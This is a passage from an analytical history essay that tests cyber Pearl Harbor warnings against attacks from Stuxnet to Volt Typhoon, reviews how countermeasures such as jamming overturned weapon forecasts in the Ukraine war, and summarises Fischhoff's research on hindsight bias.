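Press accounts made the result sound more conclusive. The Los Angeles Times' *In Theory, Reality, U.S. Open to Cyber-Attack* reported that the team had penetrated computers controlling the electrical grids of Los Angeles, Washington and other cities, which is hard to reconcile with the slides. John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, said in 1998 that the Pentagon had made the team prove it knew how to take down the power system without letting it do so, but the Pentagon didn't publish the proof.

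The exercise was good evidence that attackers could get into military computers, and weaker evidence that they could cause a long blackout. It provided no evidence that a blackout would make Washington change its policy toward North Korea, which was the imaginary attackers' goal.

The scenario's plan for overloading the 911 emergency line was plainly weak. The red team assumed that if it emailed large numbers of people to say the line had failed, they would all call 911 to check. The computer security writer George Smith pointed out in *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1998) that many Internet users could already recognize a hoax, and that many people who relied on 911 had no email.

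In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible strikes on Iraq, hackers broke into a series of military computers. The intrusions looked coordinated, and officials considered whether Iraq might be behind them. On February 26 the FBI served warrants on two 16-year-olds in California. In their slides, the Joint Chiefs acknowledged that the boys had not damaged systems or data, but asked what a determined and sophisticated attacker could do. Smith thought the episode showed that officials panicked over nuisances. Both readings are fair, because the intrusions showed that the computers were poorly secured but not how much harm an attacker could do once inside.

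Officials also relied on a multiplier, as the Air Staff had done with its casualties per ton. News reports and official documents often repeated the claim that hackers had intruded on Pentagon computers 250,000 times in 1995. The Defense Information Systems Agency had received about 500 reports. It believed that only 0.2 percent of intrusions were reported, so it multiplied by 500. When the agency attacked the Defense Department's own computers as a test, about one attack in 150 was reported. At that rate, 500 reports would have meant 75,000 intrusions. Kevin Ziese, who had led the Air Force's investigation of a well-known break-in, said that even the reported incidents included users' mistakes and harmless probes.

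Smith also noted that a main author of the Defense Science Board report was an executive at SAIC, which sold computer security to the government. That is a reason to check the report's figures, but it doesn't make them wrong.

### Panetta's conditions

The warnings continued through the next decade. In 1998, members of the hacker group L0pht told a U.S. Senate committee that a small group of skilled hackers with enough resources could shut down communications and utilities. Specialists were divided. Casey Dunlevy, a computer security researcher, rejected the idea of a cyber Pearl Harbor outright in Government Executive's *Computer security officials discount chances of 'digital Pearl Harbor'* (2003).

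In 2010, Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism adviser, and Robert Knake published *Cyber War*. They imagined an attack that blacked out more than 150 American cities, set refineries on fire, derailed trains and killed thousands of people. They thought several governments could already do this in fifteen minutes. Clarke also used Schwartau's phrase, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Cyber Pearl Harbor'*.

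The most famous warning came on October 11, 2012, when Leon Panetta, the defense secretary, spoke to business leaders in New York. Panetta (2012), in *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack*, said hackers could derail trains loaded with lethal chemicals, contaminate cities' water and shut down the power grid across large parts of the country. Together, he warned, such attacks could be a cyber Pearl Harbor that would cause "physical destruction and the loss of life" and "paralyze and shock the nation".

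Panetta's warning gives us three conditions to test: destruction, deaths and national paralysis. He gave no date or probability, and he said "could", so strictly speaking no event can prove him wrong. He also said that the most destructive scenarios would combine several computer attacks with a physical attack on the country, which most retellings leave out.

Panetta had recent evidence for his warning. Two months earlier, a virus called Shamoon had wiped more than 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the state oil company. Panetta also said that intruders had already entered the control systems of some American infrastructure. He wanted his audience to support a cybersecurity bill that had stalled in Congress.

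In *Cyber Pearl Harbor*, Lawson and Middleton (2019) traced the metaphor from 1991 until just before Russia interfered in the 2016 presidential election. They counted the ways people used it and closely read their rhetoric. They found that its meaning had stayed much the same for 25 years and centered on catastrophic damage to infrastructure. Government officials did most to spread it, often without saying who might attack or giving evidence, and the news media repeated their claims uncritically.

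That is strong evidence about how officials argued but much weaker evidence about the danger, because an official with good secret evidence may still give a vague speech. Lawson and Middleton also argue, in C4ISRNET's *Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor* (2019), that constant worry about doomsday made it harder for Americans to see the threats they actually faced. A study of speeches and articles can't establish this, since it doesn't measure what the agencies were doing at the time.

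### Stuxnet to Viasat

The table compares the best-known attacks with Panetta's conditions. The figures for damage are estimates.

| Attack | Physical destruction | Known deaths | Paralysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, 2009–10 | About 1,000 centrifuges | 0 | None |
| Ukrainian grid, December 2015 | Little | 0 | 225,000 customers without power for up to six hours |
| Ukrainian grid, December 2016 | None | 0 | A fifth of Kyiv without power for about an hour |
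| NotPetya, June 2017 | Data on a very large number of computers | 0 | Many Ukrainian offices and services, for days |
| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | None | 0 | Fuel shortages in the southeastern United States |
| Viasat, February 2022 | Tens of thousands of modems disabled | 0 | Part of one satellite network |

Stuxnet comes closest to a cyber Pearl Harbor in physical destruction. This computer worm attacked the equipment Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz, changing the speed of the centrifuges until some broke, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Journalists identified it as a joint American and Israeli operation, but neither government has officially confirmed this. It destroyed roughly a tenth of the centrifuges at the plant, but Iran replaced them and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

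The two attacks on the Ukrainian grid caused the first confirmed blackouts from hacking. In 2015 hackers took over the controls of three electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers one after another. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. The hackers, whom Western governments later identified as a unit of Russian military intelligence, had been in the companies' networks for at least six months.

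Joe Slowik, an analyst at the security company Dragos, concluded in 2019 that the attackers in 2016 had also tried to disable relays that protect equipment from dangerous currents, so that engineers would damage the grid when they turned the power back on. This part of the attack failed because of a programming mistake. If Slowik is right, the attackers intended more harm than the small outage they caused.

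NotPetya did far more economic damage. The same Russian unit hid it in an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian businesses used to file taxes. It scrambled each computer's contents beyond recovery, then spread on its own to other machines on the same network. Within hours it reached companies around the world that had offices in Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. NotPetya also hit Rosneft, Russia's state oil company.

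A White House estimate put the total cost of NotPetya at more than $10 billion. The White House didn't publish its method, so the figure is only a rough guide. By that estimate, Hurricane Harvey did about twelve times as much damage in the same year. In Ukraine, NotPetya disrupted banks, ministries, an airport and payments on the Kyiv subway. It arguably met the condition of national paralysis there for a day or two, but did not come close to meeting it in the United States.

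Criminals, not a foreign state, caused the most visible disruption of American infrastructure by cyberattack. In May 2021 a gang used a stolen password to enter the business network of Colonial Pipeline, which carries close to half of the East Coast's fuel, and demanded a ransom. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution and restarted it five days later. Drivers who rushed to fill their tanks made the shortage worse. The incident supports the warnings in that a weak attack on an office network caused a regional shortage, but the disruption was reversible within days.

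Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was a better test, because a leading cyber power had strong reasons to do as much harm as it could. About an hour before the troops crossed the border, Russian hackers erased the memory of modems on a satellite network run by the American company Viasat. The attack also cut remote access to about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, but the turbines kept turning. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, first called it a huge loss of communications. Months later he explained that the army had mainly used satellite links as a backup, so the loss mattered less than people had assumed.

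Other Russian attacks that spring erased data at government offices and companies. In April, Ukrainian defenders and outside security firms stopped an attempt to black out part of the country with an updated version of the 2016 software. A Carnegie Endowment analysis judged Russia's performance underwhelming and indecisive, and suggested that a poor choice of targets was part of the reason. From October 2022, Russia attacked the Ukrainian grid with missiles and drones instead, causing much longer blackouts than its hackers had.

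### Why destruction was harder than break-ins

Most people who warned of a cyber Pearl Harbor reasoned that attacks would be easy because breaking in was easy. The political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) that breaking in was only a small part of the problem. Most governments could not have carried out the Stuxnet attack on Iran's enrichment plant. The plant's control network had no connection to the Internet, so the attackers had to get their worm inside on contractors' equipment or removable drives. They also needed to know which controllers Iran used and how it had arranged the centrifuges, and they reportedly practiced on real centrifuges of the same type.

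Lindsay concluded that such attacks give strong states a modest additional advantage over weak ones, contrary to the common belief that hacking helps the weak. His argument is convincing for sabotage of one carefully chosen machine. It applies less well to NotPetya, whose creators could do billions of dollars of damage without understanding any of their victims' machinery. It also depends on the necessary skill remaining scarce, which AI could change.

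The historian of technology Rebecca Slayton compared the costs of cyber attack and defense in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2016–17). She argued that cyberspace as a whole has no single balance, because costs depend on each organization's skill and the attacker's goal. Stealing a file is usually cheap, while producing a precise physical effect can be very expensive. She estimated that Stuxnet very likely cost its makers much more than it cost Iran.

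Her estimate counts against the common claim that offense is always cheaper. But Stuxnet got in, so Iran's costs don't show what a successful defense would have required. Slayton also thought each side probably valued the outcome at about a hundred times what it spent. If so, the cost ratio would have had little effect on the decision to attack, because a government that expects to gain $100 for each dollar it spends will go ahead even if attack costs several times as much as defense.

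Erik Gartzke, another political scientist, questioned the last step in the warners' argument in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013), asking what an attacker would gain. A blackout is temporary, so it is useful in a war only if troops can seize something before power returns. An attacker without troops nearby would anger the victim and gain nothing lasting. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor to keep the American fleet away while it conquered Southeast Asia, and it still lost the war.

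It is also hard to threaten a cyberattack effectively, because the victim can fix the flaw if the government says which one it will exploit, and may not believe a threat that isn't specific. Gartzke's argument explains why a calculating government would hold back, but it doesn't cover terrorists who want to kill people for its own sake, or leaders who misjudge what an attack will achieve, as Japan's leaders did in 1941.

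*The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer 2021) gives a more general explanation by comparing hackers to spies. Both use an opponent's own systems against him, and both usually fail if he finds them, because he can arrest the spy or delete the software. As a result, an attacker who gains speed, intensity or control tends to lose some of the other two. Maschmeyer defines speed as how soon an operation produces effects after it starts. Intensity is how badly the attack hurts each target and how many targets it hits. Control covers both the systems the attacker has entered and the effects of the attack.

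A large attack is hard to keep hidden because there are more organizations that might notice it, and one discovery can alert all the others. Suppose each organization that the hackers enter has a 1 percent chance per month of noticing them, independently of the others. If they enter ten organizations and wait six months, the chance that at least one will notice is about 45 percent. With a hundred organizations, it is more than 99 percent.

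The main cases fit Maschmeyer's theory fairly well. Stuxnet's makers kept enough control to break particular machines, but they needed years of work, and the worm still spread far beyond Natanz, which is how a Belarusian security firm found it in June 2010. NotPetya's makers gave up control, and it hit Russian companies as well as Ukrainian ones. Maschmeyer examined five major disruptive operations against Ukraine and found them of limited use to Russia. He published his theory a few months before the 2022 invasion, so he can't have fitted it to the war that followed.

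Jason Healey, a historian of cyber conflict, argued in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (2022) that Maschmeyer had ignored several key factors in judging cyber operations to be of limited use. Maschmeyer replied in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022) that hackers can serve many purposes but become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent.

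The trilemma is a weaker reason to dismiss an attack prepared over years than one improvised in a crisis, because an attacker who is in no hurry can accept a loss of speed. A government that expects a war in ten years could spend those years quietly entering the networks it wants to disable, though it would still risk discovery.

### The harm that came instead

James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, made a much better forecast than Panetta did. According to C4ISRNET, he had told Congress before the Russian operations of 2016 that "cyber Armageddon" was not the real threat. In his annual assessment of February 2015, he predicted continuing low-to-moderate attacks from many sources, whose damage would add up.

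Crime has done much of this damage. Americans reported losing $16.6 billion to Internet crime in 2024, according to the FBI, more than NotPetya is thought to have cost worldwide. Most of the losses came from fraud rather than break-ins. Hackers who lock hospital computers for ransom have also contributed to deaths. The health economists Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay estimated that such attacks killed between 42 and 67 patients on Medicare, the American public insurance program for elderly and disabled people, from 2016 to 2021. They inferred this from higher death rates among patients who were in hospital during an attack, so nobody can say which patients would have lived. The condition of "loss of life" has probably been met, but slowly, through many separate crimes committed for money.

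Chinese hackers stole records on about 22 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management, which disclosed the theft in 2015. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian hackers had tampered with an update from the software company SolarWinds and used it to enter the networks of at least nine federal agencies. Some politicians and commentators called these acts of espionage a cyber Pearl Harbor too. A Cato Institute paper rejects the label because neither caused anything like the death and destruction that the phrase implies. The prediction would be almost impossible to disprove if any serious breach counted as a Pearl Harbor.

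In 2016 Russian hackers used phishing emails to steal messages from Democratic Party officials and arranged for their publication. James Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, said that by concentrating on infrastructure Americans had built a "cyber Maginot Line" that opponents easily moved around. The comparison is apt in a way he may not have intended. The real Maginot Line was meant to divert the Germans, and France was defeated because it guarded the other route badly. Similarly, the theft of politicians' email does not mean that money spent protecting power stations was wasted.

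### The case for the warnings

The warnings led to defenses, some of which may have prevented attacks. According to Martelle, Eligible Receiver led directly to a joint task force for network defense, which the Pentagon set up in December 1998 and which became today's Cyber Command after several reorganizations. Congress never passed the bill that Panetta wanted, but in February 2013 President Obama ordered agencies to share more information about threats with companies and to develop security standards for infrastructure. In Ukraine, companies and officials learned from the attacks of 2015 to 2017 what to expect, and American military specialists helped search Ukrainian networks in the weeks before the invasion.

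The warnings may have helped prevent the attack they predicted, but this is harder to check than it was for bombing. German aircraft did attack London, so historians can compare casualties in crowded and less crowded districts. No large attack on American infrastructure has taken place, so we can't compare how well-defended and badly defended companies fared in one. Intruders got into Colonial Pipeline's network through an old account that needed only a password, which suggests that many companies had ignored the warnings.

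The absence of a catastrophe is also weaker evidence than it seems. The table shows the probability of no cyber Pearl Harbor in the 13 years after Panetta's speech and in the 34 years after Schwartau's testimony, assuming the chance of one is the same every year.

| Chance per year | No attack in 13 years | No attack in 34 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 77 percent | 50 percent |
| 5 percent | 51 percent | 17 percent |
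| 10 percent | 25 percent | 3 percent |

Anyone who in 1991 put the chance of such an attack at 10 percent a year was almost certainly wrong. An estimate of 2 percent can't be ruled out, and a 2 percent annual chance of thousands of deaths would justify a great deal of spending. Few of the people who gave warnings offered a number, but officials who spoke for decades as if an attack were imminent seem to have had a figure closer to 10 percent in mind.

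The chance also varies from year to year. The governments best able to attack the United States have been at peace with it, and they know that it could strike back. Thirteen years without such an attack are therefore weak evidence of what they would do in a war. In 1939, London had gone more than twenty years without an air raid, and the Blitz began the next year.

China appears to have prepared for such a war. In May 2023 Microsoft reported that a Chinese state group it called Volt Typhoon had entered the networks of infrastructure companies in the United States, including in Guam, which has major American bases. In February 2024 American and allied agencies added that the group had compromised communications, energy, transport and water organizations and had been inside some of their networks for at least five years. The hackers were hard to detect because they mostly used administrative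 tools already on the victims' computers.

The networks the group had entered contained little worth spying on, so the agencies concluded that it wanted to be able to disrupt services in a crisis. The Chinese government denies any involvement. But *The Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials at a private meeting in Geneva the previous December had made indirect remarks that the Americans present took as an admission and a warning about support for Taiwan.

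These intrusions are the best evidence for Panetta's claim that foreign hackers were preparing to attack infrastructure. They also fit his qualification, since a war over Taiwan would combine computer attacks with physical ones. But they don't show that such an attack would paralyze the country. In many cases the agencies had confirmed that the group had access to office networks, not that it could operate the pumps and switches. In Ukraine, attackers did reach the switches in 2015 and 2016, and the blackouts lasted only hours. American companies have removed the intruders they found, but nobody outside the Chinese government knows how many they missed.

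## Countermeasures and overturned forecasts in Ukraine, 2022 to 2026

The war in Ukraine has also overturned several forecasts about conventional fighting. Many analysts expected Russia to win quickly in 2022, and many expected Ukraine to break through the Russian lines in 2023. Others had concluded from Azerbaijan's defeat of Armenia in 2020 that armed drones would decide future wars. The war has lasted long enough for each side to counter the other's weapons several times, which makes it a good case for studying how adversaries adapt.

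### The quick victory of 2022

In early February 2022 General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, told lawmakers in closed briefings that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of a full invasion, and that 15,000 Ukrainian and 4,000 Russian soldiers might die. This account comes from Fox News' *Gen. Milley says Kyiv could fall within 72 hours*, which relied on unnamed congressional sources. The Bulwark's *How Did the Experts Get Ukraine So Wrong?* quotes similar public forecasts. In November 2021 scholars at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) wrote that Russian forces would probably overrun Kyiv "in a matter of hours". In January 2022 *The Economist* wrote that Russia might reach the city as easily as American forces had reached Baghdad in 2003.

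Russia invaded on February 24 and abandoned its attack on Kyiv about five weeks later. In April, Fox News reported, Milley told Congress that the war could last years. By November he put Russian losses at well over 100,000 killed and wounded (Copp, 2022, *‘Well over’ 100,000 Russian troops killed or injured in Ukraine*). That total isn't comparable with the 4,000 deaths in the forecast, because it includes the wounded and covers almost nine months of fighting.

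The Russian plan depended on Ukraine's government collapsing. Columns of vehicles drove toward Kyiv on a few roads with little protection, and Ukrainian troops ambushed them. CNAS (2022) describes a discussion in which specialists noted that Russian officers had falsified reports about their units, and that the plan ignored Russia's own doctrine and had no single commander. An analyst who had carefully studied that doctrine would therefore have predicted a different invasion.

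In *The Russia-Ukraine War* (2024), Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien call this a large analytic failure. They argue that experts grossly overestimated Russia, were far too certain, and discouraged Western governments from arming Ukraine before the invasion. If they are right about the aid, the forecast made a Russian victory more likely.

Renz (2023), in *Western Estimates of Russian Military Capabilities and the Invasion of Ukraine*, disputes most of this. Renz says a quick Russian victory was far from a consensus forecast, and that politicians and pundits ignored specialists who had warned against exaggerating Russian strength ever since Russia seized Crimea almost unopposed in 2014. Renz also thinks it is hard to verify whether a better estimate would have brought Ukraine more weapons. This is a fair defense of many specialists, but their warnings were not predictions that Russia would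 fail to take Kyiv.

### The breakthrough of 2023

In September 2022 Ukrainian troops broke through thinly held lines near Kharkiv and recovered thousands of square kilometers in less than two weeks. Ukraine and its allies then planned a larger offensive toward the Sea of Azov, which would have cut Russia's land route to Crimea. *The Washington Post* reported in December 2023 that American, British and Ukrainian officers had thought Ukraine could reach the sea in 60 to 90 days in the best case. American intelligence agencies gave the offensive only about an even chance of success.

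The attack began in early June 2023. That November Valery Zaluzhny, Ukraine's commander in chief, told *The Economist* that his troops had advanced just 17 of the roughly 100 kilometers to the sea in five months. He said four months should have been enough to reach Crimea, according to NATO's textbooks and his own staff's calculations.

Russia had spent the winter and spring digging trenches and antitank ditches and laying mines. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, of the London research institute RUSI, reported that Russian engineers had deepened some minefields from the 120 meters in their doctrine to up to 500 meters. A standard Western mine-clearing charge, a rope of explosives that a rocket pulls across the field, opens a lane about 100 meters long. At that depth, crews needed five charges instead of the two they had expected, and Russian artillery and helicopters could hit the vehicles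 waiting behind them. After heavy losses in the first weeks, the Ukrainians sent small groups of infantry forward on foot, which saved vehicles but was much slower.

Anyone who extrapolated from Kharkiv was relying on evidence about a Russian army that was short of men and had not dug in. The minefields only partly explain the failure. Ukraine also divided its forces among three directions, gave its new brigades only a few months of training and had little air support.

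### Satellite-guided shells and bombs

A GPS receiver in a shell or bomb needs signals from at least four satellites. These signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out. RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* explains that a good receiver can filter out everything coming from the jammer's direction and use satellites in other parts of the sky. The defender can then add more jammers, so that interference comes from several directions.

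The Excalibur is an American GPS-guided 155-millimeter artillery shell. DOT&E (2014), the Pentagon's weapons testing office, rated a new version operationally effective after a trial in the Arizona desert and estimated its reliability at 97 percent. In Ukraine the shell did well at first, but its accuracy fell as Russia adapted, according to two confidential Ukrainian reports that The Japan Times (2024) describes. The Kyiv Post gives *The New York Times*' figures from these reports, which cover nearly 3,000 shells. The Sun Journal carried *The Washington Post*'s account. Dan Patt, a defense technology researcher, gave different figures in written testimony for the House Armed Services Committee's *Too Critical to Fail* hearing in March 2024. Defense One (2024) quoted his spoken remarks.

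| Account | Hit rate at first | Hit rate later | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyiv Post | 55% (January 2023) | 6% (August 2023) | Seven months |
| Sun Journal | Over 50% (early 2023) | Under 10% | Several months |
| Patt, written | 70% | 6% | Six weeks |
| Defense One, quoting Patt | 70% | 6% | "A few months" |

All four accounts report that the hit rate collapsed, but they differ on how fast. Patt's two accounts also differ on how long a Ukrainian radio lasted before it needed reprogramming. The written one gives about three months and the spoken one three weeks. The Ukrainian figures are better evidence of how fast the hit rate fell because they come from direct observation. However, gunners fired far fewer shells in the later months and observers missed many of the impacts, so the true rate may not have been 6 percent. The officials who discussed the reports also wanted upgrades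 from Washington. Even so, Ukrainian gunners had stopped using the Excalibur, partly because programming it took a lot of work, and the United States had stopped sending it.

If a shell costs about $100,000, the usual estimate, each hit costs about $180,000 at the January hit rate and $1.7 million at the August rate.

The JDAM, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one, surprised the Russians in February 2023, but within weeks jamming was making bombs miss by 65 feet to three-quarters of a mile. The United States and the manufacturer delivered a more resistant version in May. Russia increased its jamming over the summer, and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July. The Ukrainian assessment still put the rate above 60 percent for much of the year.

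Other guided weapons held up better against jamming than the Excalibur, so its record doesn't show that jamming defeats guided weapons in general. Nearly 90 percent of the GBU-39 bombs that Ukrainian aircraft dropped hit their targets, although a ground-launched version did badly for several reasons, including jamming. Britain's Storm Shadow missile was less vulnerable because it also compares the ground below with a stored map.

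### Drones after Nagorno-Karabakh

Azerbaijan defeated Armenia in a 44-day war over the region of Nagorno-Karabakh in the autumn of 2020. Its Turkish and Israeli drones destroyed about sixty air defense systems early in the war, and some commentators called drones a "magic bullet" or announced the end of the tank. Azerbaijan's success cast doubt on a prediction that Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann had made in 2016 in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation*, that drones would not be decisive in conflicts between states because air defenses could shoot them down.

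Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) defended the skeptics in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*. They divided the case for a drone revolution into three claims:

1. Drones favor the attacker because air defenses struggle to detect them.
2. They help weak armies because they are cheap and simple.
3. They make close combat unnecessary.

"Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War" argued that air warfare since the 1960s has been a contest between hiding and finding, in which drones, like other aircraft, have to avoid detection. Armenia lost that contest in the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war because its air defenses were mostly obsolete and poorly connected, and its crews lacked skill. Azerbaijan flew old An-2 biplanes by remote control as bait. Armenian crews revealed their positions when they switched on their radars to track the biplanes, and Azerbaijan attacked the radars.

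Azerbaijan was also the stronger side, with more than three times Armenia's defense budget. Its soldiers still had to take the decisive city, Shusha, in street fighting. About 400 special forces troops reached it after a five-day march through forests and ravines, and fog kept the drones from helping them against Armenian armor.

The first months of the war in Ukraine fit this argument. The Turkish Bayraktar TB2, which Azerbaijan had used, destroyed Russian vehicles and air defenses early in the invasion. Once Russia had organized its air defenses, Ukraine could rarely risk flying it near the front.

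But Calcara and colleagues had limited their study to drones weighing more than 600 kilograms, and mentioned the small commercial drones in Syria mainly to say that they had achieved little. The most important drones in Ukraine are first-person-view drones (FPVs), which weigh a few kilograms and cost a few hundred dollars. The pilot wears goggles that show the view from the drone's camera and flies the drone into a soldier or vehicle.

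### Jamming, cable and interceptors

Jamming worked against small drones too, because most of them depended on a radio link to the pilot. In the spring of 2023 RUSI estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. Pilots changed frequencies, and soldiers put jammers on vehicles and in trenches. In February 2025 Watling and Reynolds estimated that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets.

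Russia began using drones controlled through fiber-optic cable in the spring of 2024. Each drone unwinds a thin glass cable that carries the pilot's commands and the video, so there is no radio link to jam. The spool is heavy, and the cable can snag or break. Russian crews used these drones to attack the main supply road into the part of Russia's Kursk region that Ukraine had captured, and Ukraine lost most of that territory in March 2025. By then Ukraine was building its own fiber-optic drones. Both sides have since covered roads with nets, given soldiers shotguns and hunted the pilots.

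Russia also sends long-range drones based on the Iranian Shahed against Ukrainian cities, sometimes hundreds in a night. Patriot missiles cost about $4 million each, which makes them too expensive to use against so many drones. In 2025 Ukraine began large-scale use of small, fast interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars. If it takes four $2,500 interceptors to destroy a $35,000 Shahed, Ukraine spends about 29 cents for each dollar Russia spent on the drone. By early 2026 Ukraine's commander in chief was crediting interceptors with more than 70 percent of the Shahed-type drones shot down around Kyiv. Russia has fitted some of its drones with jet engines, which make them much harder to catch.

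Ukraine's long-range attacks have also grown. CSIS's *Russian Blood and Treasure* reports that Ukrainian drones and missiles have hit Moscow and Saint Petersburg, and that attacks on Crimea have disrupted fuel supplies and closed beaches.

### What the casualty shares mean

The best evidence against Calcara and colleagues is the number of soldiers that drones now kill and wound. In March 2025 Roman Kostenko, the secretary of the Ukrainian parliament's defense committee, told *The New York Times* that drones caused about 70 percent of casualties on both sides. Watling and Reynolds attributed 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment to drones.

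These figures are uncertain, partly because drones film their own hits and artillery doesn't. The drones' share can also rise without drones becoming deadlier. If drones cause 300 casualties in a month and other weapons cause 700, the drones' share is 30 percent. If a shortage of shells then cuts the other weapons' total to 200, that share doubles to 60 percent. Ukraine was very short of shells in early 2024. Still, drones would have to do a great deal of damage to get close to 70 percent.

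We can't infer which side a weapon favors from its share of casualties. Artillery caused most of the casualties on the Western Front, where for years neither side could advance far. In January 2026 CSIS calculated that Russia's main offensives since early 2024 had advanced only 15 to 70 meters a day. Constant drone surveillance and drone strikes make the ground near the front deadly to cross, which mostly hurts the attacker. So the claim that drones don't shift the balance toward attack has held up well on land, although small drones probably helped slow the attackers.

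The skeptics were less accurate about weak armies. Calcara and colleagues observed that the losing sides in Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh had not turned to drones to offset their inferiority. Ukraine did turn to drones when it was short of shells and soldiers, though it used foreign money and parts, and Russia soon had huge numbers of drones too.

Amos Fox, cited in the Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?*, goes further and argues that drones are strategically irrelevant because they can't take or hold ground. That standard is too strict, since artillery can't hold ground either. *The drone revolution?*, a review of this debate, criticizes the debate for sorting analysts into believers and skeptics with little room in between. An analyst can reasonably think that drones have changed how soldiers fight and die without making it easier to conquer a country.

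### How opponents adapt, and why forecasts leave it out

An opponent can counter a weapon directly, as Russia did by jamming GPS, or avoid it. After American HIMARS rocket launchers arrived in June 2022, Russia moved many ammunition depots beyond their range of about 80 kilometers, much as U-boats had surfaced to escape ASDIC. This protected the shells but forced Russian trucks to carry them farther, so a weapon can be useful even when the enemy avoids it. A side can also exploit its enemy's reaction to a weapon. Ukraine built wooden copies of HIMARS launchers, and Russia, eager to destroy the real ones, fired cruise missiles at them.

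Suppose a weapon hits its target 70 percent of the time for four months, until the enemy finds a countermeasure, and 10 percent for the next eight. If troops fire the same number each month, the average hit rate for the year is (4 × 70 + 8 × 10) / 12, or 30 percent. A trial result of 70 percent would overstate that average more than twofold. If troops notice the decline and fire only a third as many in each of the last eight months, their average hit rate rises to 46 percent, but they get about 15 percent fewer hits over the year.

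Secrecy is one reason forecasters leave this step out. Neither side wants to reveal its best jamming before a war. A senior American defense official told *The Washington Post* that the Pentagon had expected Russia to defeat some guided weapons, but outside analysts had no figures like the Excalibur's hit rates, which became public only in 2024.

Tests also tend to use targets that don't fight back. The Excalibur shell's 97 percent reliability measured how often it worked, not how often it would hit an enemy that had months to practice jamming it. General Dan Caine, then the nominee for top American military officer, told senators in 2025 that twenty years of war in "permissive environments" had weakened the country's electronic warfare skills, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Caine*. He also said the country's simulations were poor.

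The people who pay to test a weapon usually want it. The US Army ordered 757 of the new Excalibur shells nine days after the testing office published its report in June 2014. The order wasn't improper, but an army that has chosen a weapon has little reason to fund a second trial that gives a skilled team six months to defeat it.

Adaptation can also fail. Some weapons are hard to counter, and some countermeasures are too expensive, create new weaknesses or arrive too late. Late in the war of 2020, Armenian forces fielded Russian jamming equipment that worked well against Azerbaijan's drones, but there was too little of it to change the result. According to the Ukrainian figures, the Excalibur's hit rate took about seven months to collapse. At that pace, it would have stayed fairly close to its peak throughout a 44-day war, so anyone who forecasts a weapon's value also has to estimate how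 long the war will last.

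## Which judgments were errors and which only look so afterwards

Criticism of the Pentagon for not testing the Excalibur shell against a skilled jamming team is partly fair, because Pentagon officials expected jamming. The rest of the criticism may come from hindsight bias. We now know that Russian jamming ruined the shell, and knowing an outcome makes it look more foreseeable than it was. The same bias affects any verdict on the French generals of 1914 or the Admiralty of 1937.

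### Fischhoff's experiments

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) describes the experiments that began most of the research on this bias. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know about. One described the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and fought in mountains that suited their tactics, and the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". The students then estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes.

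One group read only the passage. For each of four other groups, Fischhoff added a sentence that presented one of the outcomes as the real one, so three of the four sentences were false. The table gives the average estimates for the Gurkha war, with 20 students in each group.

| Outcome | Estimate by students who read no outcome | Estimate by students who read that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (true) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
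| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff also used a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, students who read that an outcome had happened thought it had been more likely than other students did, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The reported outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who read that the British had won rated the officers' late caution 5.78 out of 7 for relevance, while those who read that the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11.

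A higher estimate isn't necessarily a mistake, because we can learn something about the odds from an outcome. Someone who learns that the British won may reasonably conclude that they were stronger than they seemed in the passage. So in a second experiment Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. In a third, students guessed what other students who didn't know the outcome had answered, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. Asking now what Joffre or Gamelin should have expected is much the same task.

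Later studies differ only slightly on the size of hindsight bias. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small average effect, a correlation of 0.17, which is equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations. It estimated that the share of people whose decisions the bias might change ranges from none in some conditions to a maximum of 7 to 27 percent. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations. If the estimates follow a bell curve, the average person who knew the outcome gave it a higher probability than about 65 percent of those who didn't. The effect was smaller for real events and case histories than for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities.

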